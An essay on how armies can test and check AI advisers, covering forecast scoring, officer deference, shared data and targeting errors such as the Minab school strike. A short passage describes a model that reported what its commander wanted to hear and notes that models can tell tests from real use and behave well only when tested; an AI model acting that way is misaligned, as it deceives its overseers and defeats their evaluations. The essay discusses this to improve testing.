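The Mark 1's crew could set up a problem, read the dials and compare them with a printed answer. A program that labels vehicles in pictures can be tested in much the same way, on pictures of vehicles that people have already identified. In both cases, good results are reassuring only about similar problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of an image program trained on winter or European scenes and then used to find tanks in a desert. The program's confidence score may not alert the operator to an error, because such programs can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

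Language models are harder to test because the answers may have been in their training data. In the forecasting study, at least one model gave some outcomes a probability close to certainty, a sign that this may have happened. The researchers tried to remove the leaked questions, which left 414 of the 568. The models' errors were just as strongly correlated on those, so leaks did not explain the correlation. But an army that tested a model on published wargames or famous battles could easily mistake recall of the outcome for good judgement.

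Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use, because test questions tend to leave out the clutter of a working file. This matters little for a program that labels tanks, but a great deal for the vehicle-counting model that learned to report what its commander wanted to hear. A model that behaved well whenever a question looked like a test would pass every test of this kind, however many the army ran.

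The best defence is to make the test look like ordinary work. Testers could take last month's real vehicle returns, which no outsider has seen, change a few of the numbers and put them among today's. They would have to repeat this whenever the model changed. If they use another language model to mark the answers, they should check its marking against answers that people have verified. When Kim and colleagues had language models mark answers to exam questions, the markers gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

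Such tests are useful even when they do not reproduce the decision the commander cares about. They can show that a model adds up fuel badly or repeats an opinion it finds in the file, which a commander should know before relying on the model for anything larger.

### Results that may not settle anything

Eisenhower could trust Stagg's two-day forecasts because someone had scored them against the weather. Such scoring also works for a program that labels vehicles. It works less well for plans, because a plan's results may not show whether the advice was good. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, says it also works less well for judgements of what the enemy intends.

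Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as how many tanks are near the river, has a right answer, and more data can bring you closer to it. A mystery has no objectively correct solution, and the best way to persuade the enemy to give up the river is probably one.

Questions about human behaviour are hard even when they have answers. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even though weather follows well-understood physical laws and people have observed it for a long time. Armies know much less about what makes an enemy commander act, and he may change his mind because he expects to be predicted. Poor validation was a weakness of military forecasting long before language models, and the paper cites research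 that found few tactical or operational models had ever been properly validated unless they rested on physics.

Armies can still score more forecasts than they usually do. A commander cannot score "the enemy intends to defend the river", but every evening his staff can have the model estimate the chance that a particular enemy battalion will move within a day. After two months they would have about 60 estimates to compare with what happened. If the model had put the chance at 80% on 20 of those evenings, the battalion should have moved after about 16 of them. This is much like what Robinson did with the weather. It would show whether the model deserves any trust on small questions about the enemy, but not whether the enemy's next surprise will resemble anything he has done before.

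Pfaff proposes judging officers and their software together by whether they "fit" the situation, meaning that they notice what matters, explain it plausibly and learn from what happens. He compares this to a predator, which does not have to catch everything it chases. His advice to keep revising is sound, but language models are good at writing plausible explanations, so plausibility is a poor test of them. The predator comparison also leaves out how much worse a failed strike can be than a missed meal, because the strike may kill a family.

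Outcomes are hard to learn from even when people count them. The US military introduced Maven into its operations in Somalia in December 2017. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), the monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. Known civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to about 0.5 per strike. But in the same period the United States also loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concluded that there was no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the extra deaths, and a commander could learn very little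 from them about whether to trust it.

### What officers do with the advice

A check is useful only if officers are willing to act on its results. There is little evidence on whether they are, and much of it comes from exercises rather than controlled experiments.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, during a course for officers on the staffs of theatre armies, the Army's regional headquarters. One team could use Donovan, a product that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged this at first, but the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as it was allowed to. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The officers realised this thirty minutes into play, and one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to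 Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In an exercise on 1 July 2025, student strategists used an AI model to help them respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the one the model had first given them, so they had not simply copied it. But neither the students nor the model raised Taiwan, which an instructor thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf took this as evidence that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission by one model is not enough to show that, especially as the students missed the subject too, but it does suggest that a commander should not count on a model to bring up what nobody has asked about. Room 40's codebreakers failed Jackson in the same way in 1916, when they answered only his question about the call sign.

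An earlier study suggests the opposite. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, simulated a crisis over Taiwan. According to Hill and Blair, the leaders taking part were reluctant to act on AI recommendations and slowed down to question the system's logic. Hill and Blair see this as a problem because the enemy may be faster, but it could also be what a commander should do with a recommendation that might start a war.

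Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. To measure how far officers favour a machine over a person, researchers would have to present the same flawed plan to some teams as an AI's and to others as a colonel's, then count how many in each group objected. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the officer who said the machine had approved the plan would have deferred just as readily to a senior human planner. Human sources can also escape challenge, as Willoughby's figures largely did in Tokyo.

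Officers may also defer more to an AI over time. Pfaff cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. If a system is wrong once in a thousand recommendations, an officer who reviews 50 a day will encounter a mistake about every 20 days. By then he may have lost the habit of checking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers will also check less because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

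### Rivals, questions and someone who knows the source

Eisenhower's forecast drew on three rival centres. A commander can get several answers from AI in a minute, but they may all repeat the same opinion. The most useful rival is probably a short estimate that an officer writes before anyone looks at the model's answer. Wilcox and Metcalf likewise advise planners to think about a problem before they put it to an AI. The officer's estimate may be worse than the model's, but it will not have the same faults, provided he did not base it on a summary the model wrote.

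The rival also needs different information, and Maven makes that harder to arrange. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called it a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the operator at the front to the president. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. A shared picture can keep units from shooting at each other because they disagree about where the enemy is. But when Willoughby, in Tokyo, undercounted the Chinese, the CIA in Washington was at least writing its own papers. If Washington had been reading his figures from the same screen as Tokyo, it would have had less reason to doubt them.

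Questioning an AI adviser works better for some questions than others. A commander can ask the system what has changed since yesterday and compare the answer with yesterday's reports. Asking why it recommends the northern road is less useful, because the stated reason may not be the real one. Tedder's question about confidence is still useful if someone records how often the system is right. Suppose a program has labelled 1,000 vehicles as tanks with 90% confidence. If about 900 of them turned out to be tanks, its confidence is accurate. If only 700 did, an officer should treat its 90% as about 70%. He can make this correction without knowing how the program works, as long as the new pictures are similar to the ones already checked.

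Someone has to keep those scores and understand them. The Ultra representatives did this kind of work. The nearest modern equivalent is a proposal by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that units appoint a Responsible AI Officer to teach colleagues about a system's limits, record its mistakes and report them to a higher authority. CSET also proposes examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of units, to check that they can still use the system properly. According to Terrill, the Marine Corps is encouraging its commands to name someone to lead their use of Maven, but leading a system's adoption is a different job from telling a general when to doubt it.

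About thirty representatives were enough for Ultra because it had few recipients. Today's systems have far more. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, had more than 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had received training, about one in 40. Most users are probably not choosing targets and may need little training for office work. But the Pentagon could not give every user an adviser like Captain Gardner, so it would have to choose which decisions are important enough to need one.

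Transportation Command came closer to the Ultra arrangement during the war with Iran. It put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor, next to the officers who used their tools. They built about 33 tools in two weeks, with a first version due within 24 hours of each request, and about half were still in use months later. An officer who doubted a figure could ask the person who wrote the program where the figure came from. But on that schedule, the programmer would have had little time to find out under what conditions the program failed.

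### When one system does all three jobs

In most of the cases so far, different people gathered the information, did the calculation and recommended what to do. At Essay, a reconnaissance pilot could contradict Hut 3. A gunner could tell from where the shells fell that a fire-control computer was wrong, and Tizard could challenge Lindemann's arithmetic. Each of these checks worked because the person making it did not depend on what he was checking.

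American targeting has also usually involved several people in turn. According to Defense One (2026), after a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that must not be hit, such as schools. A specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven compresses at least some of these stages. Its users can identify targets, weigh their options and track the results without leaving the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

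Suppose an army's database lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers moved out two years ago and a clinic moved in. An AI system finds the building in the database, works out which bomb would destroy it, and writes a recommendation that calls it a barracks. The lawyer reads the recommendation and sees nothing wrong with attacking a barracks. The steps appear to support one another, but they all depend on the same out-of-date entry.

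If three officers each miss one targeting error in five and work from separate sources, all three will miss the same error only once in 125 times. If they all read the same database entry, all three may miss it as often as once in five. This kind of failure can happen without AI. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reviewers checked the coordinates against a database that held the same error. An AI system that does every step makes such a failure more likely because there are fewer points at which somebody might check a different map.

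On 28 February 2026 a missile destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NDTV reported that later investigations raised questions about whether outdated intelligence and failures in the targeting process had contributed. The United States has not acknowledged the strike, according to Banner and Backbone, and the published evidence does not establish what part, if any, Maven played. An outdated record could also have misled a staff working on paper. In either case, the remedy would have been to compare the record with a recent picture of the building or ask someone who knew the town.

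A single system could make that comparison easier by showing the date of the last photograph beside every target, or by withholding any target that nobody has looked at for six months. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that such systems should, in theory, make double-checking easier. But the date could have been entered wrongly, so some of the checking has to use information that did not come through the system.

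The same applies to checking the results. After the clinic is destroyed, a drone films the rubble and the system records a hit on a barracks. Unless somebody on the ground reports who was inside, the army will count the strike as a success and trust the system a little more next time.
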